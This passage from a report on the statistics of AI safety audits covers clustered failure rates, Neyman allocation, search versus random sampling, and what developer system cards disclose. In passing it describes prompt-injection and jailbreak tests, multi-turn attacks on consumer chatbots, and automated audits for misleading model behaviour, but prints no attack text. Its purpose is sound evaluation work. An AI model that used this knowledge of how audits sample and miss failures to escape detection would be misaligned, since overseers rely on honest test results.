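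When responses are clustered, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a beta-binomial model. In this model, each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. Kaur advises against dividing the number of responses by the design effect and putting the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

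If every configuration failed 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 responses from one configuration would be 8%. If failure rates instead varied between configurations, with an average of 5% and r = 0.05, that chance would be 28% under the beta-binomial model, because many configurations would have rates well below the average. Finding no failures in one configuration is therefore weaker evidence about the others than a binomial calculation suggests.

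An audit can have too few clusters even when it has many responses. With k randomly drawn configurations as the clusters, the auditor should replace the multiplier of 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated variance. The multiplier is then 2.02 for 40 configurations, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for 5.

Even the t distribution gives a poor interval if one configuration is far worse than the rest. Suppose nine configurations never fail and the tenth fails half the time. The average failure rate is 5% and the t interval runs from −6% to 16%, however many responses the auditor collected from each configuration. Ten configurations are too few to show how common such bad ones are, whatever formula is used. The auditor should report the ten rates individually and test more configurations.

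## How should the budget be divided, and how much should go to searching for failures?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the 12,000 responses are divided evenly. An auditor who knows roughly where the model fails, and how much traffic each language carries, can estimate the overall failure rate more precisely from the same number of responses by dividing them unevenly. But that division leaves few responses for languages with little traffic, and it is a poor way to find the worst configurations.

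### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

Suppose English carries 80% of the invented model's traffic, Spanish carries 15%, and the other ten languages carry 0.5% each. The model fails 1% of the time in English, 5% in Spanish and 20% in the other ten, so its overall failure rate is 2.55%. The auditor treats the ten small languages as one stratum, samples at random within each of the three strata, and weights the results by traffic.

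Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of responses, and proportional allocation follows traffic. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, also takes into account how much the results vary within each stratum:

n_h ∝ W_h × S_h

Let n_h be the number of responses in stratum h, W_h its usage weight and S_h the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate p. The variance of the estimated overall rate is the sum of W_h²S_h²/n_h across the strata. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim show in *TS-Neyman* (2026) that adding one response to a stratum reduces this variance by W_h²S_h²/[n_h(n_h + 1)]. If the auditor always adds the next response to the stratum with the largest reduction, n_h becomes proportional to W_h × S_h as responses accumulate.

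In the example, the standard deviations are 0.099, 0.218 and 0.400. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.080, 0.033 and 0.020, so the strata receive about 60%, 25% and 15% of the responses. The table compares this split with three others, with standard errors in percentage points:

| Rule | Responses (English / Spanish / other ten) | Overall | English | Spanish | Other ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
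| Equal | 4,000 / 4,000 / 4,000 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Proportional | 9,600 / 1,800 / 600 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 1.63 |
| Neyman | 7,220 / 2,965 / 1,815 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Same precision everywhere | 546 / 2,622 / 8,832 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Neyman allocation would match the precision of proportional allocation with about 9,100 responses, 24% fewer. The gain is modest because the standard deviation grows much more slowly than the failure rate. The model fails 20 times as often in the small languages as in English, but the standard deviation is only four times as large. These sample sizes assume that responses are independent, so the design effect would raise all of them.

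Equal and proportional allocation perform equally well here, but equal allocation can do much worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits that could check only 200 answers. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. The confidence groups differed greatly in size, so equal allocation used many of its labels on groups that hardly affected the total. An auditor can anticipate this problem by making a table like the one above from rough guesses at the failure rates.

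### Minimum quotas for small languages

The best split depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. To estimate all three strata equally well, the auditor would allocate responses in proportion to each stratum's variance, p(1 − p), regardless of traffic. This gives 74% of the budget to the ten small languages and 5% to English, and almost triples the standard error of the overall rate (last row of the table). To measure the difference between English and the small languages as precisely as possible, the auditor would split responses between them in proportion to their standard deviations, which is about one English response for every four from the small languages.

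Neyman allocation gives the ten small languages three times their share of traffic, but that is still only 1,815 responses, or about 181 per language. The 95% margin of error for each language is 5.8 points either way, too wide to reliably distinguish a 16% failure rate in one language from a 24% rate in another. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising one average can leave too few responses for groups that matter for fairness or safety, and recommend a minimum quota for each stratum.

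Quotas for small languages can add little error to the overall rate. If the auditor collects 400 responses in each of the ten small languages and divides the other 8,000 between English and Spanish by Neyman's rule, the margin of error for each small language falls to 3.9 points, while the standard error of the overall rate rises only from 0.12 to 0.13. A quota of 600 narrows the margin to 3.2 points but raises the overall standard error to 0.15.

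### When some responses cost more

Suppose a model can judge the English and Spanish responses, but the other ten languages need human judges, which makes each response nine times as expensive. If a response in stratum h costs c_h, the rule becomes:

n_h ∝ W_h × S_h / √c_h

With enough money for 12,000 English responses, the auditor would collect about 5,540 responses in English, 2,280 in Spanish and 460 across the other languages, and the overall rate would have a standard error of 0.16 points. With the 60/25/15 split, the same budget would cover only 5,430 responses, and the standard error would be 0.18 points. Under the first allocation, 35% of the money would go to the small languages. Each would still get only about 46 responses and have a margin of error of more than 11 points, so quotas matter most where responses are expensive.

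The auditor might instead let a model judge everything and use human labels only to measure the judge's errors. Choi and colleagues studied 56 pairs in which one model judged another's exam answers, and calculated that this method would have taken fewer human labels than having people check a random sample directly in only six of them. It saved labels in none of the pairs on a second exam, which had questions about images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet measuring its errors well enough would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The calculation also undercounts the labels the method needs, because it leaves out those used to find enough wrong answers to test the judge on. The result could differ for safety failures, which are usually rarer than wrong exam answers.

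### Pilot, estimate, reallocate

Neyman allocation requires standard deviations that the auditor does not know before the audit. Adaptive allocation learns them along the way:

1. Collect a small pilot in every stratum, say 50 responses each.
2. Estimate each stratum's standard deviation from its pilot failure rate.
3. Divide the remaining responses in proportion to usage weight times estimated standard deviation.
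4. Combine the strata, weighting each by its traffic.

A small pilot can make this plan fail if it contains no failures. At a failure rate of 1%, 50 English responses will all pass 61% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so step 3 gives no more responses to English, which has 80% of the traffic. The audit would report a 0% failure rate for English, with no apparent uncertainty, from only 50 responses. The estimated overall failure rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, nine times that of a correct Neyman allocation.

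A simple fix is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to every stratum before step 2. A stratum with no failures in 50 responses then has an estimated failure rate of 1.9%, and English receives the largest share of the remaining budget.

Pooling the pilot and later responses in step 4 also tends to make the failure rate look too low. A stratum whose pilot shows too few failures by chance gets few further responses, so its estimate stays low, while a stratum whose pilot shows too many gets more responses, which dilute the error. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating one overall estimate from the pilot and another from the later responses, then averaging the two with weights fixed before the audit.

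### How much adaptive methods save

*TS-Neyman* uses Thompson sampling to allocate responses one at a time. After a pilot, it keeps a probability distribution for the variance in each stratum. Before each new response, it draws one variance per stratum from these distributions, calculates how much another response would reduce the error if those variances were true, and picks the stratum with the largest reduction. A stratum with few responses has a wide distribution, so the variance drawn for it is sometimes large enough for the stratum to be picked again.

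Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of online comments. They divided the comments by the classifier's confidence into five strata, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 31%. With 100 to 2,000 labels, the method's mean squared error stayed within about 8% of that of the ideal split, which is calculated from the true variances. At most budgets, it was roughly 7 to 14% lower than with equal allocation. The simple pilot method in the list above had up to 16 times the mean squared error of the ideal split, and a version that updated its estimates after every label had up to 34 times. Both were worse than equal allocation at every budget, so a fixed split is the better choice for an auditor who will not guard against empty pilots.

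Pass-or-fail labels are a large part of the reason. In a separate simulation with continuous scores, the version that updates after every label came within 2% of the ideal after a pilot of five observations per stratum.

Shen and colleagues applied adaptive allocation to repeats, treating each question in a fixed benchmark as its own stratum. Their method estimates each question's variance from the pilot results for all the questions, so a question whose pilot responses all passed still gets a positive variance estimate. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, it reduced the variance of the average score by 13% with eight responses per question and by 34% with 64. Knowing the true variances would have reduced it by about 60%. A version that used only each question's own pilot results reduced it by just 6 to 9%, even though the researchers chose its settings with hindsight.

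A cheaper model can replace a pilot. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer every question ten times, grouped the questions by how much the meaning of those answers varied, and gave more labels to the groups with less agreement. Compared with simple random sampling, this reduced the squared error of the larger model's estimated score by up to 28% with 70 labels, which makes an interval about 15% narrower. The method needed 15 to 28% fewer labels for the same precision, averaging 22.9% fewer across four benchmarks. In one comparison it achieved nearly all the gain that the true standard deviations would have given, while equal and proportional allocation achieved about half.

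An auditor testing a new version may already have such a guide in the old version's responses. If the new version fails in different places, the split will be less efficient, but the estimate will still be unbiased as long as the auditor samples at random within each stratum.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated a different quantity, the number of prompts that a model handles correctly more often than a chosen threshold, such as 90% of the time. They sampled each new response from the prompt where they expected it to most reduce the uncertainty about that number. This took 43 to 44% fewer responses than cycling through all the prompts on two agent benchmarks, and over 50% fewer on a comparison of two chatbots.

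On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method saved nothing at a threshold of 95%. GPT-4o mini refused most of the requests nearly every time, and checking that each one met the threshold used up the budget. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the savings were 54 to 84%. The method saved least when testing whether failures are very rare, which is often what safety auditors want to know.

### Searching for the worst configuration

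The auditor can look for the worst configuration by treating the audit as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Each configuration is a machine and each response is a pull. The auditor returns to configurations that have failed often, but keeps trying some that have had few responses. Elimination methods do this in rounds, dropping the configurations that look safe and using the remaining budget on the rest.

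*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best configurations rather than for failures, but the method works in the same way. Each configuration combined a model, a prompting strategy, a temperature and a length limit, and the goal was to find those that no other configuration beat on both accuracy and speed. At the largest budget, the paper's elimination method picked the wrong set in 0.4% of runs on mathematics questions, compared with 2.6% for an even split. On questions about everyday physics, the error rates were 15% for elimination and 27% for an even split. At the smallest budgets, the even split did about as well, because early results are too noisy to justify dropping any configuration.

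These error rates come from a subset of only 14 configurations. The full sets had 108 and 132 configurations, and many were tied or nearly tied, so Xue and colleagues did not try to identify the exact best set. An auditor with 1,440 configurations should expect the same difficulty and aim to find some very bad configurations rather than the single worst one.

A bandit method can choose only from the auditor's list, but automated auditing agents can go beyond it because they write their own messages, read the responses and try again. An agent examining the phone company's assistant might find that the assistant's short answers omit warnings, then ask about several medicines to look for a dangerous omission.

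Such agents can find failures that no item covers, but they also miss some, as Google DeepMind's agent did with Gemma. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Before relying on such a result, the auditor could check how often the agent finds deliberately planted faults.

### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Search picks cases that seem likely to fail, so those cases fail more often than the rest. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) measured this with 17 models that classify computer code and 13 ways of choosing 200 test cases. On the task of recognising duplicated code, random samples contained about 41 failures, while a method that favoured cases where the model was uncertain found about 92. Dividing 92 by 200 would give an estimated failure rate of 46%, more than twice the true average of 20%.

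An auditor can correct for this if the search picked cases at random with known probabilities. Let yᵢ be 1 if case i fails and 0 if it passes, and let πᵢ be its probability of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate across all N cases is:

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the tested cases

For example, 100 of the 1,000 cases on a list look risky. The auditor tests 50 of those at random and finds 20 failures, then tests 100 of the other 900 and finds two. The raw failure rate is 22/150, or 14.7%. But the risky cases had a one-in-two chance of selection and the others had a one-in-nine chance, so each failure found counts as two among the risky cases and nine among the others. The estimated failure rate for the whole list is (20 × 2 + 2 × 9)/1,000, or 5.8%.

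The estimate is unbiased because case i adds yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ, so its expected contribution is yᵢ. Weighting strata by their size follows the same principle, with equal probabilities inside each stratum.

Every case must have some chance of selection, however, and very small chances make the estimate unstable. A failure with a one-in-1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 failures if it is selected and as none otherwise. The Hájek estimator reduces this instability by dividing by the sum of the tested cases' weights instead of N, but introduces a slight bias. In one of Asgari and colleagues' comparisons, with cases chosen the same way, the typical error was 35 percentage points with Horvitz–Thompson weights and 6 with Hájek's.

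The methods that found the most failures also remained inaccurate after weighting. The one that found 92 had a typical error of 11 points, against 2.5 for simple random sampling. The most accurate method, which divides cases into strata that cover the whole range of risk, had an error of about 2 points but found no more failures than random sampling. Mildly favouring risky cases was a reasonable compromise. In spotting maintenance problems in code, this approach found 89 failures instead of 80 and was about as accurate as random sampling.

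Weighting cannot correct for how an auditing agent finds failures, because nobody knows how likely the agent was to write a given message. If the auditor makes a message that caused a failure into a new test item and runs it under randomly chosen configurations, the results estimate how often the model fails on that item, but not how often users send such messages.

### Random sampling or search

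Random sampling, unlike a search for failures, supports claims about untested configurations without a model of how failures are distributed. It also lets the auditor compare results between audits, whereas a search may find more failures next year only because the search has improved. When failures are common, random sampling finds plenty of them anyway, as it did in the JHipster study.

The main reason to search is to find rare, serious failures. Suppose the model gives a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 responses. A random sample of 12,000 responses would miss the problem 30% of the time, yet a service that sends a million responses a day would give about 100 dangerous doses daily. A search aimed at questions about doses might find one quickly, and a single confirmed case can be enough for the developer to act. Past failures can also guide a search, and M3-Test's learned test order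 found far more failures than random choice.

The hypothetical auditor needs both. The next table divides the budget among a random core allocated by Neyman's 60/25/15 split, a quota of 300 extra random responses for each small language, and search. The failure rates come from the core and quotas combined and exclude the search results.

| Core | Quotas | Search | Standard error, overall rate (points) | 95% margin, each small language (points) |
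|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.8 |
| 9,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.13 | 3.8 |
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.23 | 4.2 |

The third row is a sensible default for an audit that must publish failure rates. Moving half of the core to quotas and search raises the standard error of the overall rate by only 0.04 points. This increase matters even less when other sources of error are included. If a single judge's strictness adds a standard error of 1 point, as in the earlier pilot, the total is about 1.01 points in both the first and third rows.

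The 3,000 search responses could start from suspicious results in the core and quotas:

1. Collect eight fresh responses in each of the 150 most suspicious configurations (1,200 responses).
2. Collect 25 more in each of the 40 worst (1,000 responses).
3. Collect 100 more in each of the eight worst, and report the failure rates from this round alone (800 responses).

The last step is necessary because the eight got that far partly by bad luck, so their earlier results exaggerate how often they fail.

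This search would still miss many bad configurations. The ten small languages have 1,200 configurations, with about three responses each from the core and quotas. If the auditor treats a configuration as suspicious when at least two of three responses fail, about 125 ordinary configurations, which fail 20% of the time, would look suspicious by chance. A configuration that fails half the time would have a 50% chance of looking suspicious. It would then have an 86% chance of failing at least three of the eight responses in the first round, which should be enough to reach the second. Its overall chance of reaching the second round is therefore only about 43%.

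Bad integrator prompts are easier to find. Each prompt has about 98 responses across the small languages, so a prompt that fails half the time in all of them would produce about 49 failures instead of 20. The auditor should therefore look for bad prompts and bad languages before bad combinations. Some of the search budget could also go to an auditing agent, especially for prompts with unusual instructions, such as the phone company's limit of forty words.

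A developer testing a model before release can fix the failures the search finds and may not need a precise failure rate yet, so it might prefer the last row of the table. An auditor who has to tell a regulator whether the failure rate in every language is below a limit should use the second row or raise the quotas further.

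## What do auditors test and report at present?

A developer usually releases a new model with a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Most of these tests compare the model with its predecessors on difficult prompts or check for dangerous abilities. Unlike the audit planned so far, they are not designed to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, and they give little information about its behaviour under integrators' prompts.

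### What developers disclose

The table covers six tests of models released in September and October 2026. The GPT-6 rows come from the test descriptions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Claude rows come from the summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which are less detailed than its full system cards. "API" means API access with no added instructions, and "claude.ai" means Anthropic's chat site with its usual system prompt.

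| Model and test | Setting | Items | Repeats | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, disordered eating | API and claude.ai | not stated | not stated | margin of error mentioned, size not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, political even-handedness | API and claude.ai | 1,350 pairs | not stated | not stated |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, elections (single requests) | API and claude.ai | 600 | not stated | margin of error mentioned, size not given |
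| Claude Haiku 5.5, coding requests | Claude Code, without product safeguards | 122 | 10 | not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, challenging conversations | without product safeguards | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, known jailbreaks | without product safeguards | not stated | not stated | 95% intervals |

None of these descriptions names the language of the prompts. OpenAI's also omit which system prompt, if any, the model received.

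Google splits its safety reporting between two kinds of document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is organised around severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while routine safety results appear in shorter model cards. The card for an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), gives multilingual safety only as a change from the previous model across "multiple languages", so readers can't work out how often the model fails in any one language.

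### The developer's own prompts

Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 show why auditors should report the system prompt with their results. Through the API, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4% of cases against 45.7%). On claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged them more often (60.2% against 52.9%). Which version does better on this measure therefore depends on the prompt.

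But Anthropic wrote both of these configurations, and an integrator's product may resemble neither. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. It added instructions to claude.ai's system prompt, which partly corrected the problem, and encouraged integrators to add comparable safeguards. A pharmacy chain that deployed the model without such safeguards would get the uncorrected behaviour.

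OpenAI tests the model without its product safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. This is sensible because a good filter could hide a weak model, but testing this way can also make a product look more helpful than it is. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that it sets its cybersecurity filters cautiously while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests they block. A test without those filters would miss these blocked requests.

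### How precise the results are

Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests in the single-request test. If these are a fair sample of such requests, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%.

The coding test supports weaker conclusions. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of 61 harmful requests, each run ten times, and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. When generalised to similar requests, Haiku's figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points if the ten runs of each request are independent, and 4.7 points if all ten always give the same result. Readers would need the results for each request to make a paired comparison of the two models.

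Anthropic uses many more repeats to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 14 computer-use scenarios and succeeded in 2 of the 2,800. Repeated attempts suit this test because a real attacker can also keep trying, but the result still comes from only 14 scenarios.

Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts they cover. On another injection benchmark, attackers had a 7.1% chance of success against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.5% per attempt. The 7.1% can't be compared directly with Fable's 0.07%, which is the rate for a single attempt on a different test.

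### Scores that are not failure rates

Anthropic's broadest behavioural test is an automated audit, in which one model investigates another in simulated situations. The audit of Opus 5.5 covered roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic had a model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Anthropic scored every behaviour even in sessions where it was unlikely to arise, and advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models.

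OpenAI gives a similar warning about its challenging conversations. It took them from production data but chose cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Testing on older models' failures can also make a newer model look better than it is.

OpenAI acknowledges that the jailbreak test has the same problem. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which therefore score worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps show whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on, but the comparison with the older models is still unfair. Prompts written to attack each model separately would be fairer.

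OpenAI came closer to sampling real use with a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The sample covers only coding inside one company.

### Which version the score describes

One model name can refer to two versions at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to that model's system card, ChatGPT moved to an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI's scores for older models in the Astra card may also come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Anyone measuring change between system cards would need to know which version each score describes.

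Developers also apply one model's results to another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation per answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could affect the risk. Anthropic reasons that because Opus 5.5 did not reach the company's higher thresholds for dangerous abilities, the less capable Sonnet 5.5 does not either.

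This reasoning is fairly safe for abilities but not for behaviour, because a stronger model's refusal rate doesn't set an upper or lower limit on a weaker one's. Haiku 5.5 is much less capable than Opus 5.5, yet it refused slightly more of the harmful computer-use tasks (82.6% against 79.5%).

Set-up errors can also change scores. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because of a misconfiguration. It recorded the correction in a public change log, where readers who had used the old figures can find it.

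### What official and industry guidance asks for

The US guidance is voluntary and still preliminary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, with comments open until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST notes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation, and it plans guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

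The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring tests of deployed configurations. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to matching a model's expected use when they draw out its abilities and tendencies, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding or tools. They have to consider planned integrations and known uses of similar models. This duty applies to systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it would not ordinarily cover a model giving the wrong paracetamol dose. Signatories can also match expected use without drawing a representative sample of integrators' prompts.

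The most detailed advice on languages comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks. It proposes three tiers, with full testing in high-priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum safety floor for languages with few resources. Developers would assign languages to tiers by risk, considering script, language family, number of speakers and where attackers operate. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users do.

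The Forum also recommends checking automated judges in each language and reporting results by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with disagreements between raters. It advises developers to test the model and the finished product separately, to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from a filter. These are good rules for reporting, and the summaries in the table above would not satisfy them. But the Forum sets no number of items for any tier and does not define the minimum floor, so a developer could follow the advice with ten prompts in Yoruba or a thousand.

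### Audits of consumer products

Outside researchers often test the products the public uses. In the Canadian *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran 420 multi-turn attacks in English and French against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The attacks covered six categories of harm from a proposed law. The researchers tested the first three products through both the API and the web application, but Meta AI only through its application because it had no public API.

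The attacks produced the full harmful content 145 times, or in 35% of runs. That average depends on the mix of systems, whose rates ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku through the API to 67% for Gemini's web application. The rate for Meta AI's application was 5% because a filter blocked most attacks before the model could answer.

ChatGPT failed in 62% of runs through the API and 38% through the application. The researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, but the application mostly served GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5. They note that the application's safeguards, the change of model or both could explain the difference. The 38% is still the relevant figure for someone choosing a chatbot, provided the application continues to serve the same mix of models.

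Steel and colleagues conclude that French results largely track English ones, apart from one Gemini model, but their sample is too small to establish this similarity. ChatGPT's API failed in 67% of English runs and 57% of French ones. These percentages are consistent with 30 runs in each language, which would give a 95% interval for the difference of about −14 to 34 points, even if the runs were independent. The Gemini model failed in 77% of English runs and 47% of French ones, and the interval for that difference, roughly 7 to 53 points, excludes zero.

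The researchers also chose not to measure excessive refusal, arguing that products that refuse too much already lose out to competitors. The audit therefore cannot show how much of a product's safety comes from refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The researchers describe Meta AI's filter as blunt.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) reports a study in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of news questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists working in 14 languages judged about 3,000 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

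The common questions make the four assistants easier to compare, and the journalists could judge answers about their own countries. The broadcasters chose to take part, so the 14 languages are not a random sample. Different journalists also judged each language, so some differences between countries may reflect stricter marking, as in the safety institutes' joint exercise. Neither this study nor the Canadian audit shows how the same models behave inside other firms' products.

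### Why developers test so few configurations

Cost is a good explanation for why agents are tested narrowly. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* puts the cost of running Opus 5.5 through ten demanding capability tests at $8,708. Repeating them in all 1,440 configurations of the invented audit would cost about $12.5 million.

Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. For short conversations with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per response, generating the 288,000 responses in the full grid would cost about $4,000, although long reasoning would raise the total. Human judging at $5 per response would cost $1.44 million. A developer that trusted an automated judge could therefore test far more system prompts than the two in Anthropic's summaries, at least in languages where it had checked the judge.

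Qualified judges are scarce for some subjects. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testing for biological weapons risk in another language requires both expertise in biology and native fluency. Developers reserve these experts for the models that seem most dangerous. Anthropic, for example, used only automated tests of Haiku 5.5's biological and chemical abilities because the model was not at the frontier.

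Confidentiality limits these tests further. The prompts can contain information useful to an attacker, and each translator or translation service adds a risk of a leak. Export controls may also restrict who can read the prompts. These are strong reasons to test weapons risks in few languages and keep the items private, but they don't apply to questions about a child's fever. They also don't prevent a developer from publishing the number of items, the languages and the intervals.

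### What embedded evaluators could change

Outside evaluators have usually had little time and limited access. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release and tested the model's abilities on five tasks. It studied whether the model could greatly speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

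Both companies have since announced closer access for outside evaluators. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

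Evaluators with this kind of access could draw the private sample of integrator prompts described earlier and confirm which snapshot answered each request, if their scope included traffic records. But a team studying sabotage or dangerous abilities may have no reason to draw such a sample. The agreements would therefore have to include this work explicitly and allow evaluators to publish the failure rates and the number of configurations tested.

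## What can an audit claim about configurations it did not test?

Suppose the auditor is allowed to publish the results, and the model has passed every test. The developer wants to announce that the model is "safe in 12 languages". The auditor's method of choosing tests determines how much of that claim the audit supports.

### Four kinds of claim

| Subject of the claim | Example | What the auditor needs |
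|---|---|---|
| Tested configurations | "The model passed 50 questions in Swahili under the phone company's prompt." | The responses, and a judge with known error rates |
| A sampling frame | "At most 16 of these 1,440 configurations would fail such a test." | A random draw from a complete list |
| Covered combinations | "The tests paired every language with every prompt." | A covering array and a list of its factors |
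| Anything outside the frame | "The model will also be safe in Hausa." | An argument that the untested case resembles the tested ones |

Readers can easily overrate a claim about covered combinations. Even if a language-prompt pair passes on all 25 of its responses in the 480-row array, it could still fail about 11% of the time.

Claims about configurations outside an audit's sampling frame rest on argument, because those configurations had no chance of selection. The same argument can be nearly right for one model and badly wrong for another. A common one is that a model that gives safe medical advice in English will also do so in other languages, since the medical facts are the same. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, put matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models and scored the answers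 from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful). A frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, while five small models that run on ordinary computers averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa.

The study covers only 128 responses and one frontier model. Its two raters often disagreed about which answers were harmful, mainly because they differed on whether a garbled reply to an emergency counts as harm. But the second rater, working blind, found the same gap between the small models and the frontier model. Oladimeji and colleagues describe a safety claim based on English tests as inapplicable to Hausa rather than false. An auditor who extends a claim to an untested language should state the premise, such as "failure rates in Hausa are close to those in Swahili", so that someone else can test it.

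### No failures in 12,000 responses

Suppose the auditor draws 240 of the 1,440 configurations at random, collects 50 responses from each and finds no failures. For now, assume that the judge detects every failure.

If a configuration fails at rate p and its responses are independent, the chance that n responses all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

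(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 50 responses it gives an upper bound of 6%, close to the exact Clopper–Pearson bound of 5.8%. A configuration that passed all 50 tests could still fail about one response in 17. This bound applies to one configuration that the auditor names in advance. The bound rises to 15.6% if it must hold for all 240 configurations at once with the same overall confidence.

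A different calculation bounds the number of bad configurations in the grid. Call a configuration bad if it would show at least one failure in such a test. If M of the 1,440 are bad, the chance that all of them are among the 1,200 that the auditor did not draw is:

(1,200/1,440) × (1,199/1,439) × (1,198/1,438) × …, with M factors

If 16 of the 1,440 configurations were bad, the audit would have a 5.3% chance of missing all of them. With 17, the chance would be 4.4%. The auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at most 16 are bad. This definition of "bad" captures severe problems more reliably than mild ones, because a configuration that fails 1% of the time would show a failure in only 39% of such tests.

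The same reasoning applies to anything else that the auditor drew at random. Suppose the 40 integrator prompts came from a longer list and the 200 items from a large pool of similar questions:

| Unit | Number tested without a failure | What could still be bad (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in one configuration | 50 | 5.8% of its responses |
| Configurations in the grid | 240 | 16 of 1,440 |
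| Similar questions | 200 | 1.5% of the pool |
| Integrator prompts | 40 | 7.2% of the longer list |

If the developer's list has 5,000 prompts, as many as 360 could fail a test like this one, even though the auditor has 12,000 clean responses.

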